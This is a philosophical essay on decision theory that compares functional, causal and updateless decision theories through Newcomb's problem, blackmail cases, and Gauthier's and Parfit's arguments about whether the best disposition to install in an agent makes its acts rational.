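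A theory can evaluate something directly or indirectly. MacAskill's example of indirect evaluation is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. Suppose the best set forbids lying, with no exception for a case where a lie would do more good than the truth. An act utilitarian would approve of the lie in that case, but Hooker would condemn it because his theory evaluates rules directly and acts indirectly.

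MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The standard for winning is checkmating the other player's king, but a beginner who looked only to that standard would have no idea how to open. She does better with rules of thumb, such as advancing the king's pawn first, not moving the queen early, and valuing a rook above a bishop. Similarly, act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, but they may do more good by almost never lying and by being kind to their friends than by calculating total wellbeing each time. Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could in principle satisfy its criterion with every act, and might satisfy it less often after coming to believe in it, for example because other people noticed that she treated them as means to an end.

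That last example is closer to Newcomb's problem than chess is. Chess players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate far enough, and a player with unlimited time and memory wouldn't need them. Better calculation would not help the utilitarian whose friends distrust her, because they are reacting to the way she decides. Nor would it help a CDT agent facing Newcomb's predictor. However fast she calculates, she will find box B empty 99 times in 100. So a causal decision theorist has two separate reasons to install something other than CDT. The agent may be unable to do the calculations, and others may treat her worse for doing them.

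Neither reason requires him to give up CDT as a criterion. One can describe a procedure that outputs only acts that meet a given criterion, but accepting the criterion doesn't commit anyone to building that procedure. Installing a procedure is itself an act, and he judges it by its effects. So in Newcomb's problem he installs a procedure that one-boxes, knowing that the agent's later act will fail the CDT criterion.

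### Two readings of FDT

MacAskill could not tell from the FDT paper whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant to assess acts, agents, characters, procedures or the outputs of procedures. He collects the passages in which they appeal to the utility that agents achieve, and finds that they measure it in several ways. Sometimes they count the utility that people who follow FDT get in their lives. Elsewhere they count what an agent would get on average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, or what she gets "in expectation", without specifying when she forms the expectation. In at least one passage they count what she would get in worlds where she had observed something else.

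These measures can rank the options in a single choice differently. When the agent sees the million in the transparent box B, taking only that box earns more on average over many plays, but taking both earns more in the situation she sees.

The measure MacAskill finds most often is the utility an agent would collect over her lifetime by running a theory. If that is the intended measure, FDT is an answer to the installer's question and assesses acts indirectly: an act is right if it conforms to the best procedure. In that case, he argues, FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which philosophers propose as criteria for assessing acts directly. He finds it odd to devote a paper to comparing the three as rivals.

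The table sets FDT, on each of two readings, beside the theories MacAskill uses as models.

| | Directly assessed | Test for an act |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | acts | how much wellbeing it produces |
| Hooker's rule-consequentialism | sets of rules | whether it conforms to the best set |
| CDT | acts | the expected utility of its effects |
| FDT as a theory of procedures | decision procedures | whether the best procedure yields it |
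| FDT as a theory of outputs | outputs of the agent's function | expected utility if her function returned it |

On the first reading of FDT, the charge is fair against anyone who recommends a procedure without saying which acts are rational. But a theory that judges acts indirectly can still compete with one that judges them directly. Hooker and the act utilitarian are rivals, since one condemns a lie that the other approves. Likewise, someone who holds that an act is rational if the best procedure yields it contradicts CDT about the full transparent box. She has not changed the subject, because she has made the transfer step and offers a new criterion for acts. She still needs an argument for that criterion, and a high lifetime score for the procedure is not yet one.

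FDT's proponents can also reject the first reading. MacAskill mentions in passing that FDT strictly assesses the outputs of an algorithm, and he doubts that this affects his objections, but it does affect this one. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* introduces EDT and CDT as the leading "theories of rational action" and offers FDT as a new theory that avoids the counterexamples to both. Levinstein and Soares also note that FDT is about which actions to perform, so the theory is meant to answer the same question as EDT and CDT.

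Schwarz treats FDT this way too in his referee report on the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to define an act's expected utility by what one should expect on the supposition that FDT outputs that act, which is a rule for ranking acts. He calls FDT's recommendations "insane", and he could hardly do that if he thought they answered a different question.

His report also gives a reason for unease about the second reading. Parts of the FDT paper suggest that FDT and CDT agents both ask what would happen if they chose a given act, and disagree only about the answer. Suppose the agent has an ordinary, empty box in front of her. Schwarz thinks it is natural to say that if she took it alone, she would get an empty box, and that Yudkowsky and Soares have to say that she would find a million in it. He allows that "if she took it alone, she would get a million" has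 a true reading when the predictor is very reliable, if one reasons from the act back to what must have led up to it. If FDT differed from CDT only in this way, it would be a version of CDT with an unusual view of conditionals.

An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. In nearly all the cases that count in favour of refusing, then, there is no demand for her to refuse. Schwarz points out that these cases can't describe what would happen if she refused, because then she would trivially be refusing. So even if FDT is read as answering the traditional question of which act to choose, the value an agent assigns to an act can come almost entirely from situations in which she doesn't perform it.

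Abram Demski, who researches theories of this family, replied in the comments under MacAskill's essay. He wrote that FDT was partly vague by design because it was meant as an umbrella term, and that UDT shows the main ideas more precisely. UDT "gets the most utility" in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. Demski had mentioned this standard in a comment on a draft, and MacAskill had already objected to it. In MacAskill's example, if he starts out believing that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds he prefers hummus, he should eat avocado by his prior, but obviously he should eat hummus.

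Demski answered that MacAskill had ranked sandwiches when he should have ranked policies, which can specify a different sandwich for each possible discovery. For example, suppose that before tasting, he thinks there is a 60% chance that he prefers avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 6.

Avocado whatever he discovers: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

Hummus whatever he discovers: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6

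Whichever he turns out to prefer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

The last policy is best by the prior, and under it he eats hummus once he has found that he prefers it. So the sandwich example doesn't refute Demski's standard, which is also much more definite than "utility achieved". Demski adds that ranking policies by the prior often gives the same result as acting on what one has learned, but the transparent boxes are one of his exceptions. There the prior describes the installer's position, before anybody has put anything in the box. An agent who can see the million no longer has those beliefs, and a precise definition of the standard doesn't explain why she should keep ranking policies by them.

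### The million Rachel was never offered

Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), replaces box B with a bank account. On Friday, a psychologist predicts whether a woman will take $1,000 if he offers it to her, and he pays $1,000,000 into her account if he expects her to refuse. On Monday, he stops her in the street and makes the offer. Irene refuses the money and turns out to be rich. Rachel takes it and finds nothing in her account. Irene then asks Rachel the usual question of why she isn't rich if taking the money was so clever.

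Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. The million was not in her account by Monday, so $1,000 was the most she could get whatever she did.

| | If she takes the $1,000 | If she refuses it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel, no deposit | $1,000 | $0 | takes it |
| Irene, with deposit | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | refuses it |

Rachel chose the best option she had, while Irene turned down the psychologist's $1,000 and is richer only because her options were better to begin with.

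Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce has Rachel say yes, which one might not expect from a causal decision theorist. She would have been better off as that type, and if she had known about the experiment in time, she would have had good reason to try to become it before Friday. Irene thinks this concedes her point. Joyce disagrees, because Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, which she can do without approving of Irene's choice, and the wish gives her no reason to refuse on Monday.

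Joyce was answering arguments from how agents fare, but his answer extends easily to claims about AI design. If a programmer takes Irene's place and an AI agent takes Rachel's, the programmer can remark that one-boxing agents get richer, and the agent can reply that this was a reason to build it differently before the forecast. Nothing in Rachel's speech depends on her being human. AI does add someone to blame, because a programmer could have settled the agent's type by choosing its code, whereas perhaps nobody could have done much about Rachel's type. But any mistake was the programmer's, and the agent would not correct it by leaving $1,000 behind.

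Schwarz argues the same way about blackmail. In his example, the victim can pay $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing now would not deter anyone later. Schwarz responds to the argument that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

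The installer and the victim can face very different stakes. Suppose paying the blackmailer costs $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, and she mistakes one refuser in ten million for a payer. An installer prefers refusers, because they lose 10 cents on average while payers lose $1 each. But the whole loss among refusers falls on the few who receive a demand by mistake. A victim who has already received the demand is choosing between losing $1 and losing $1,000,000, and the 90 cents that refusers save on average doesn't help her.

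The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar objection in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn, a defender of FDT, had asked which decision theory one would want to run, given that one might run into a blackmailer. Bentham's Bulldog replied that this was the wrong question, because someone in the situation cares only about the utility she can get from her act. The word "might" in Heighn's question puts the reader at a time before the blackmailer has picked her victims, when being the type who refuses blackmail still helps.

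A defender of FDT will say that this decision table leaves out relevant possibilities, because whether the victim gets blackmailed does depend, non-causally, on what she decides. This is a serious reply when the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, as in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, but it is weaker in Schwarz's case. A victim who is going to refuse but has still received a demand knows that the blackmailer's model predicted her decision wrongly, so the whole case for refusing now rests on the other 9,999,999 refusers.

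Schwarz grants that Yudkowsky and Soares will find paying as irrational as he finds refusing, and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He uses "on the table" in a causal sense, which someone who rejects CDT may also reject. But the example does show that the installer's average and the victim's comparison are both correct, so recalculating won't persuade either side.

### Whom the predictor punishes

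Two-boxers can explain why they end up poorer than one-boxers by saying, as Lewis did, that the riches in Newcomb's problem are reserved for the irrational. Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that irrationality is sometimes rewarded, and gives blackmail, a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin and the transparent boxes as examples. If this is right, the wealth of one-boxers is no more puzzling than inherited wealth.

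Yudkowsky and Soares object that punishing two-boxers, as Newcomb's predictor does, is not the same as punishing rational agents. She considers only whether a person will take both boxes, and she needs no opinion about whether that would be rational. Describing her as rewarding irrationality assumes that taking one box is irrational, which is the matter in dispute.

They are right about the predictor. To get her million, a person only has to be someone who will predictably take one box. She would fill box B for someone who takes one box out of superstition, or because a bad back keeps them from carrying two. A mind reader who pays only followers of EDT is different, because that reward depends on a person's theory rather than their act. Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a fair problem depends on this difference.

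But Rachel never uses the irrationality of refusing as a premise. She reasons that whether or not the money is in the account, she gets $1,000 more by taking the bill, so she should take it. She then explains why people who reason worse end up richer, and this explanation doesn't beg the question because it follows an independent argument. The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares would succeed against a two-boxer whose only argument was that the predictor rewards irrationality. But two-boxers also have the dominance argument, so they can drop the claim about the predictor and keep their conclusion.

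Critics bring the same charge of begging the question against FDT. MacAskill points out that a causal decision theorist believes two-boxing has the higher expected utility, so it proves nothing to tell him that FDT does better in Newcomb's problem. The parties disagree about what expected utility is. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, extends this to all three theories, arguing that FDT does best if we count the utility that flows from the agent's algorithm, CDT if we count the utility that acts cause, and EDT if we count the utility that acts are evidence for.

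Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that one-boxers go home richer on average. Nobody disputes this, but Rachel denies that the average measures how well people choose, because it also reflects the options they had. She would rather compare people who had the same options, and among them the two-boxers end up with more. A one-boxer will find this comparison just as biased, because holding the options equal while the choices vary ignores the predictor's reliability, without which there is no Newcomb's problem. So the amounts people win don't settle which comparison to make.

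Perhaps both sides could agree on what counts as plainly doing badly. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author discuss the standard that a person should avoid any sequence of actions she is certain is worse than some alternative. Philosophers use this standard to argue for Bayesian norms of belief and choice, for instance by describing a series of bets on which anyone who violates the norms is sure to lose. Clifton and the co-author accept the standard but think it implies less than people suppose. In their view, it rules out behaviour that nobody could model as a Bayesian's, with some prior and utility function, but leaves open which procedure a person should use to make decisions.

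In the transparent-box case, someone who refuses ever to accept a certain loss still has to decide whether to apply her rule to acts or to plans. Once she sees the million, taking one box is certain to bring her $1,000 less than taking both. But if the predictor never errs, a plan to take both boxes, made before the forecast, is certain to bring her $999,000 less than a plan to take only one when both are full.

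### Without the word "rational"

Bentham's Bulldog states the objection more bluntly than the philosophers do. He writes that decision theories are about which decisions are wise and sensible, not about which dispositions it is desirable to have "or about how you should program an AI", though he agrees those are interesting questions. In his view, people who care only about programming an AI should not present their answer as a better decision theory than the philosophers'.

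The complaint that he wins by definition is fair as a criticism of that one passage. If "decision theory" just means the study of which acts are rational, then nobody can defend the priority claim without leaving the field. But a definition can't show that an agent should take both boxes, and the name of a university subject can't show which question matters more to people who build agents. His case doesn't depend on the definition, though, because he argues separately, from cases such as MacAskill's Bomb, that FDT gives absurd advice. He also asks for consistency. Someone who claims to have refuted CDT has taken on the question that CDT answers, and can't switch to a question about engineering when their answer looks bad.

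Critics also need to say which question they think FDT answers. Bentham's Bulldog reports that, as far as he knows, no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. That is some evidence against FDT if it is an account of rational choice. But if it is an answer to the installer's question, those philosophers were judging something else when they rejected it, and a builder can learn very little from their verdict.

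He also asks FDT's defenders to justify rejecting the distinction between dispositions that are beneficial to have and dispositions that are rational. Other theorists draw this distinction and say that being disposed to resist blackmail is beneficial but not rational. Until FDT's defenders give a reason to reject it, the success of FDT agents shows only that their disposition is beneficial, which everyone had already granted.

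This dispute may only be about how to use a word. In the LessWrong post *christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano leans toward that view of updatelessness, the practice of choosing by one's earlier beliefs, as an FDT agent does in front of the full box. He thinks much of the disagreement over it is semantic. He says most causal decision theorists accept that anyone who can stop acting rightly should do so, and should become the kind of person it is good to be. Christiano thinks this affects how to reason, but he doesn't think the two sides disagree about what is true.

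Schwarz would still disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares if all three stopped using the word "rational". A dispute about a word ends when each side learns the other's usage, as when a botanist calls the tomato a fruit and a cook calls it a vegetable. Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares already agree that one-boxing is the better procedure to install in an agent who is going to meet this predictor, and that once she sees both boxes full, she would leave with $1,000 more by taking both. But Schwarz advises her to take both, while Yudkowsky and Soares advise her to take one. Neither piece of advice uses the word "rational", and she can't follow both.

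This test needs some care because giving advice has effects. A causal decision theorist might publicly recommend one-boxing in the hope that his readers would adopt it before any predictor studied them. A fair test uses a private case, in which the prediction has already been made, nobody will hear what the agent does, and she will never meet another predictor. The advice still differs in that case, so Christiano's diagnosis doesn't fit everyone. It fits an engineer and a two-boxer who agree about what to build and have argued only because each thought the other was answering the same question he was.

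Suppose someone tells the agent the answer to the installer's question, which is that the best procedure to put into an agent like her is one that takes a single box when both are visibly full. She may believe this and still wonder what to do. Similarly, a traveller who has been quoted a high price may learn that shopkeepers quote lower prices to people who never haggle. He can accept that he would have done better as that sort of customer without settling whether he should now ask for a discount.

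Redefining "rational" does not settle the agent's question either. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to reserve the word for procedures that the best theory endorses. If the agent accepts that usage, she can still ask whether to do what the rational procedure outputs or take the extra $1,000. If she instead follows Bentham's Bulldog and applies the word to acts, a defender of FDT can still ask why she cares about being rational when it has such a poor record. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the advice but stops calling it decision theory, and its readers still have to decide whether to follow that advice.

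An engineer who has chosen a procedure can say that the agent's question is not his concern. He may still disagree with Schwarz about what to build, since Schwarz would choose a CDT agent who cares about other people, but he doesn't dispute Schwarz's advice to the agent facing the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that agent's question. They say she should leave the $1,000, so they need a reason that still holds for someone who can see the million.

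## Whether the best procedure to install makes its acts rational

The transfer step would give Yudkowsky and Soares the reason they need for their advice to the agent who sees the million. In full, it is an inference from a premise about an installation to a conclusion about an act:

The premise is that procedure P has the highest expected utility of all the procedures someone could put into an agent at a given time, judged by the agent's own standards and on the information available then.

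Conclusion: whenever P later leads the agent to an act, that act is rational for her in the situation she is then in.

The premise has to mention the agent's own standards because a procedure that served only its installer would give the agent no reason to follow it. It also has to mention a time, because the agent may later learn things that the installer didn't know.

The explanation claim, that acts are rational because the best procedure yields them, implies that the best procedure never yields an irrational act. A single counterexample would therefore refute it. Showing that the best procedure yields only rational acts would not be enough to prove the claim, however, because the procedure must also explain why the acts are rational, rather than the reverse.

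We can test the transfer step on an agent whose engineer built her to refuse blackmail. A blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay and sends her a demand. As in the earlier blackmail example, paying costs her $1 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. This is the only blackmailer she will ever meet. The engineer was right to install refusal, since refusers lose less on average. The transfer step therefore implies that it is rational for her to refuse and lose $1,000,000.

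### Gauthier's farmers

Philosophers defended the transfer step before anyone applied it to AI. They usually write about dispositions, which are settled tendencies to choose in a certain way, and installing a procedure is one way of giving an agent a disposition. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier identified practical rationality with maximising utility "at the level of dispositions to choose" (quoted in Parfit 2001, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*). He wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements even when they could gain by breaking them.

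Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for this with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both do better if they help each other harvest. The neighbour will help first if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to her, so once his own crops are in, helping her will only make him worse off. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from that moment on, he won't help. She knows this, so she doesn't help him, and he harvests alone.

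He can't deceive her, because he lies badly and she judges sincerity well. He also can't sincerely tell her he will do something that he expects to have sufficient reason not to do.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. The farmer's life goes best if he deliberates in a way that has him return the help, so this way of deliberating is rational. For Gauthier, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so it is rational for the farmer to help before he leaves for Florida.

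One could reply that the farmer would merely benefit from being irrational, as a patient may benefit from overrating her chances of recovery. Gauthier answers that the comparison with belief fails. We can judge a belief by whether it is true, however the believer arrived at it. The corresponding standard for acts would be whether each act makes the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. He sees no reason to accept this standard, because the agent's aim is for her life to go well, and meeting the standard with every act sometimes defeats that aim. This fairly challenges the assumption that we must judge acts one at a time, but a two-boxer can still answer that once the neighbour has helped, the farmer has only an act left to choose.

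Gauthier accepts what this implies for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich man will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink it. Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock on the vial, if this convinced the rich man. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same million with less discomfort.

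The couch, however, works without anyone making a decision at eight o'clock. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says the same of an agent who binds herself to take one box. Her future self carries out the plan like an automaton, without deciding anything. He therefore thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box, although she could not rationally decide to take it.

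### Fisher's theory and FDT

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to fix what he considers important faults in Gauthier's formulation, and he defends the revised theory differently from Gauthier. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He proposes asking instead which theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality, and argues that his does.

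The answer may depend on what a theory of rationality is used for. Someone choosing a business partner wants to know how the candidates are disposed to behave, and a theory of good dispositions suits that purpose. But someone who has received a blackmail demand and asks a friend what it would be rational to do wants advice about an act.

In his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles both Fisher's theory and the proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned neither. All three theories are motivated by cases like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

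His later post on binding shows how someone might arrive at such theories. Suppose you would benefit from turning yourself into an agent who blindly does whatever successful agents are disposed to do. You might then think that this agent need not act blindly, and should instead choose those acts deliberately, because successful agents are disposed to choose them. Schwarz derives a family of theories this way, including Fisher's and FDT. The change from "blindly" to "deliberately" is the transfer step, which makes a disposition's success the agent's reason for acting as well as a reason for someone to install the disposition.

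### When a commitment turns out badly

Gauthier had also used the transfer step to defend nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it is rational to threaten retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when the threat fails. He withdraws this argument in *Assure and Threaten*. Someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if she had never made it, whereas the farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had never offered. Gauthier now holds that it is rational to keep a commitment only if, when the time comes, the agent expects to do better by keeping it than she would have done without any commitment.

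He shows what this costs with a riskier harvest. The farmer's life scores 5 if he harvests alone. If the two help each other, it scores 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the arrangement is worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

The farmer cannot sincerely promise to return the help whatever happens, though it seems that he should. If he is unlucky, helping would leave him with 0, which is worse than the 5 he would have had alone, so Gauthier says he should not help, and the farmer can foresee this. A promise to help only if he is lucky won't persuade the neighbour. She scores 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she stays at home, so accepting it is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. They therefore harvest separately, and he gets 5.

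An installer would have given the farmer a procedure that keeps the unconditional promise, since that procedure averages 6.4. Gauthier thinks the farmer should abandon the promise if he is unlucky, because keeping it would mean ignoring what he has learned. Gauthier therefore no longer accepts the transfer step in its general form. He also concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them looks best from every point in time.

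This revised view implies that the blackmailed agent should pay. Refusing would cost her $1,000,000, whereas she would have lost only $1 if she had never been a refuser. Gauthier allows an agent to bear a loss for the sake of a policy that has benefited her overall, and he suggests that a policy of resisting threats may be rational. But refusal would meet that condition here only if it had already protected her from about a million blackmailers demanding $1 each. He also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would harm the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could ever benefit her, and her refusal would be ruinous in the same way.

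### The robber and the coconut

Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't help the police catch him. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats no longer work on him and that he can't call the police. It is therefore rational for him to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally while it lasts, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

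Gauthier replied that these acts are rational too, because they help to convince the robber. Parfit therefore added to the case that the robber watched the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The beatings and the burning then only do harm. They still result from the best disposition the man could have had, so the transfer step implies that they are rational.

Few people will accept that conclusion, but a defender can restrict the step by saying that a good disposition makes an act rational only if the prospect of that act helps make the disposition good. The robber gives up because the man won't open the safe, and burning the manuscripts contributes nothing to that. FDT already contains a restriction of this kind. An FDT agent considers what depends on the output of her decision function, and the robber would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned. The case is therefore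 a better objection to theories that approve of everything a good disposition produces than to FDT.

Parfit has another case that this restriction doesn't handle. A man and a woman are alone on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. The man keeps threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, to make the woman his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Ignoring this threat will kill her, even though ignoring threats is what made her disposition worth having.

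Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents a version of this case to LessWrong readers as an objection to Yudkowsky. One reader commented that a better disposition is to ignore all threats except those that plainly result from a mental glitch. This works if everyone can tell such glitches from ordinary threats. It doesn't help the agent whom the engineer built to refuse blackmail, because any demand made of a refuser is the result of a mistake. If the engineer told her to refuse unless the demand was a mistake, she would always pay, and blackmailers would foresee this.

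How much of the transfer step we can accept also depends on when we ask whether the disposition is good. Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view. The table applies them to the agent with the demand and to an agent who was already disposed to take one box before the forecast and now sees the million, treating the engineer's reasons for installing a disposition as the agent's own.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent | Full transparent box | Mistaken blackmail demand |
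|---|---|---|
| (A) had reason to believe that acquiring it would make her life go better | take one | refuse |
| (B) still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better | take one | pay |
| (C) has reason to believe that having it now makes her life go better | take both | pay |

FDT agrees with (A) in both columns. (B) is close to Gauthier's position in *Assure and Threaten*, and it distinguishes two cases that FDT treats alike. The one-boxer has a million dollars because of her disposition and is still far ahead if she gives up the extra $1,000, while the refuser has gained nothing from hers.

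Parfit tests (B) by changing the island story. Suppose the woman's disposition to ignore threats saved her life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. Her disposition has done her more good than harm, so (B) still implies that she should ignore the threat and die. Parfit can see the appeal of staying loyal to a disposition to keep promises, but not to this one. (C) avoids this result, but it also lets the farmer leave for Florida without helping, since being trustworthy does him no further good once his crops are in. Gauthier set out to show that the farmer should keep his word, so he can't fall back on (C).

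### Assessing the agent and the act separately

If the transfer step fails, we can still assess both procedures and acts. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a global expected utility theory, on which the right act, disposition, rule or anything else we might evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. He prefers a causal version. In a prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be a cooperator. Being a cooperator may be best because the agent will face many such dilemmas, because past cooperators get more opportunities to cooperate, or because others can tell what she is like. MacAskill thinks the same is true of blackmail. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", since the disposition is rational and the resulting act is irrational.

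David Lewis had taken a similar position on deterrence, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would not be. Gauthier answered that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that such a policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Someone can accept a side effect of a good policy without thinking that the side effect is good or rational. A defender of FDT will object that a reliable predictor makes the act and the disposition hard to separate. That shows that the engineer couldn't have had the benefits of refusal without risking this loss, but not that the loss does the agent any good.

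According to MacAskill's theory, an agent who has received a blackmailer's demand should pay, though before he chose his victims she should have been disposed to refuse. These judgements don't conflict, because they concern different times. By the same theory, she should be disposed to pay from now on, since nobody will blackmail her again. If more blackmailers were going to study her, the judgements would conflict, because she should pay this one while being the kind of agent who wouldn't, and she can't do both. Parfit accepts a similar result for the theory that each act should be in the agent's interests. Nobody can always do what that theory counts as rational, because acquiring the best disposition is one of the acts it counts as rational, and doing so prevents the agent from doing others.

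She can use this advice only if her engineer has failed to make her a refuser. If an agent would pay on concluding that paying is the right act, the blackmailer would have expected her to pay. The same is true of an agent who follows Gauthier's revised view. An engineer who accepts MacAskill's theory therefore has to build an agent who won't act on it when she is blackmailed. This is awkward, but it doesn't make the theory false, just as the fact that some people do more good without calculating doesn't make utilitarianism false.

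### Loyalty to a past self

Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, tries to keep FDT's practical advice without claiming that the resulting acts are rational. He starts from the claim that anyone who could commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. People can't foresee every such situation, so he suggests making one general commitment now, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

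A driver rescues someone from the desert because he predicts that she will pay him when they reach the city. If she has made the commitment, she will pay. She may admit that paying is irrational, but it would feel wrong not to. Schmied compares this to telling yourself in the evening to get up early and then doing so although you don't feel like it. He describes the motive as something like cooperating with your past self. On his account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

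Schmied thinks MacAskill's theory fails to capture this. The theory evaluates many separate things, whereas Schmied thinks there is one insight, to act as you would have committed yourself to act. A disposition formed in advance may also fail to cover an unanticipated situation, but someone who has made the great commitment can work out what to do when she faces it.

By definition, it is good to have made the commitment when it could still influence the outcome. It doesn't follow that keeping it is good for an agent who has been unlucky. Schmied concedes this when he calls the later act irrational, so his theory recommends installing the commitment without implying that the acts it leads to are rational.

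Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected in the comments. He thought Schmied was asking people to give up the contest over what "rational" means in order to make some advice easier to accept. Dai thought winning that contest mattered more than the advice, since people use the word to discuss what they should do. Until someone had ruled out the simpler theory that we should do what is rational at all times, he didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that he was offering a way to start conversations and didn't think the framing ultimately worked either. He also suggested that people could instead talk about two facets of rationality, one for decisions and one for commitments.

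Speaking of two facets would keep the word "rational" but wouldn't help the agent decide how to respond to the demand. If refusing is rational in one respect and paying in the other, she still has to find out which respect should decide the matter. Under commitment theory without the two facets, she should refuse out of loyalty to her past self. A person who had made the great commitment and felt bound by it could use that answer. But the agent in the example made no commitment. Her engineer decided before she existed that she would refuse, so she has no earlier decision of her own to be loyal to. She might be loyal to her engineer, but that would need a separate defence.

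### What her being engineered changes

Gauthier's couch and Parfit's drug are crude ways of installing a disposition. An engineer who writes an agent's procedure can do it more precisely, without the uncomfortable night or the burnt manuscripts. This makes the premise of the transfer step true more often, because engineers can produce more of the dispositions that are useful to have. But it doesn't strengthen the inference from that premise to the conclusion. If Parfit's drug had been cheaper and more reliable, the man would have had more reason to take it, but burning his manuscripts would have been just as irrational.

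The engineer might say that it makes no sense to criticise the agent for refusing, because she can't do anything else. Parfit considers this defence for a woman who can't bring herself to hand over the coconut. He allows that the strength of her disposition may excuse her from some kinds of criticism, but denies that it makes her act rational. If being unable to act otherwise made an act rational, every act in a deterministic world would be rational. A badly programmed agent would then be as rational as a well-programmed one, and the engineer would have no use for a theory of rational choice.

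Engineering also removes one reason for wanting the transfer step to be true. Gauthier's farmer can't sincerely promise to help unless he believes that helping will be rational, so if helping is irrational, a clear-headed farmer loses his neighbour's help. Parfit points out that people can sometimes get around this with, for example, drugs or hypnosis, which have disadvantages of their own. An engineer has better means, because she can build an agent that never considers paying, or one that correctly works out that paying would be better and refuses anyway. Either agent gets the benefits of refusal without needing to believe that refusing is rational.

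It may still be easier to build a reliable refuser by having her believe the transfer step, especially if she reasons about everything she does. The engineer would then have good reason to install that belief. Gauthier once argued for his view in much this way. He started from the ordinary theory that an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued that, according to this theory, people should adopt his view instead, because they would do better if they believed it. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's answer. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, since the two are incompatible. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it.

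Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the ordinary theory, but Parfit argues that the benefits of a belief are never evidence that it is true. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. An engineer who expected her agent to meet this demon would have reason to install that belief too.

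## Bomb: a case in which the two questions get opposite answers

William MacAskill posted the case Bomb in September 2019 in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The agent in Bomb has no opponent, whereas we can at least picture an agent who refuses a mistaken blackmailer as standing up to someone.

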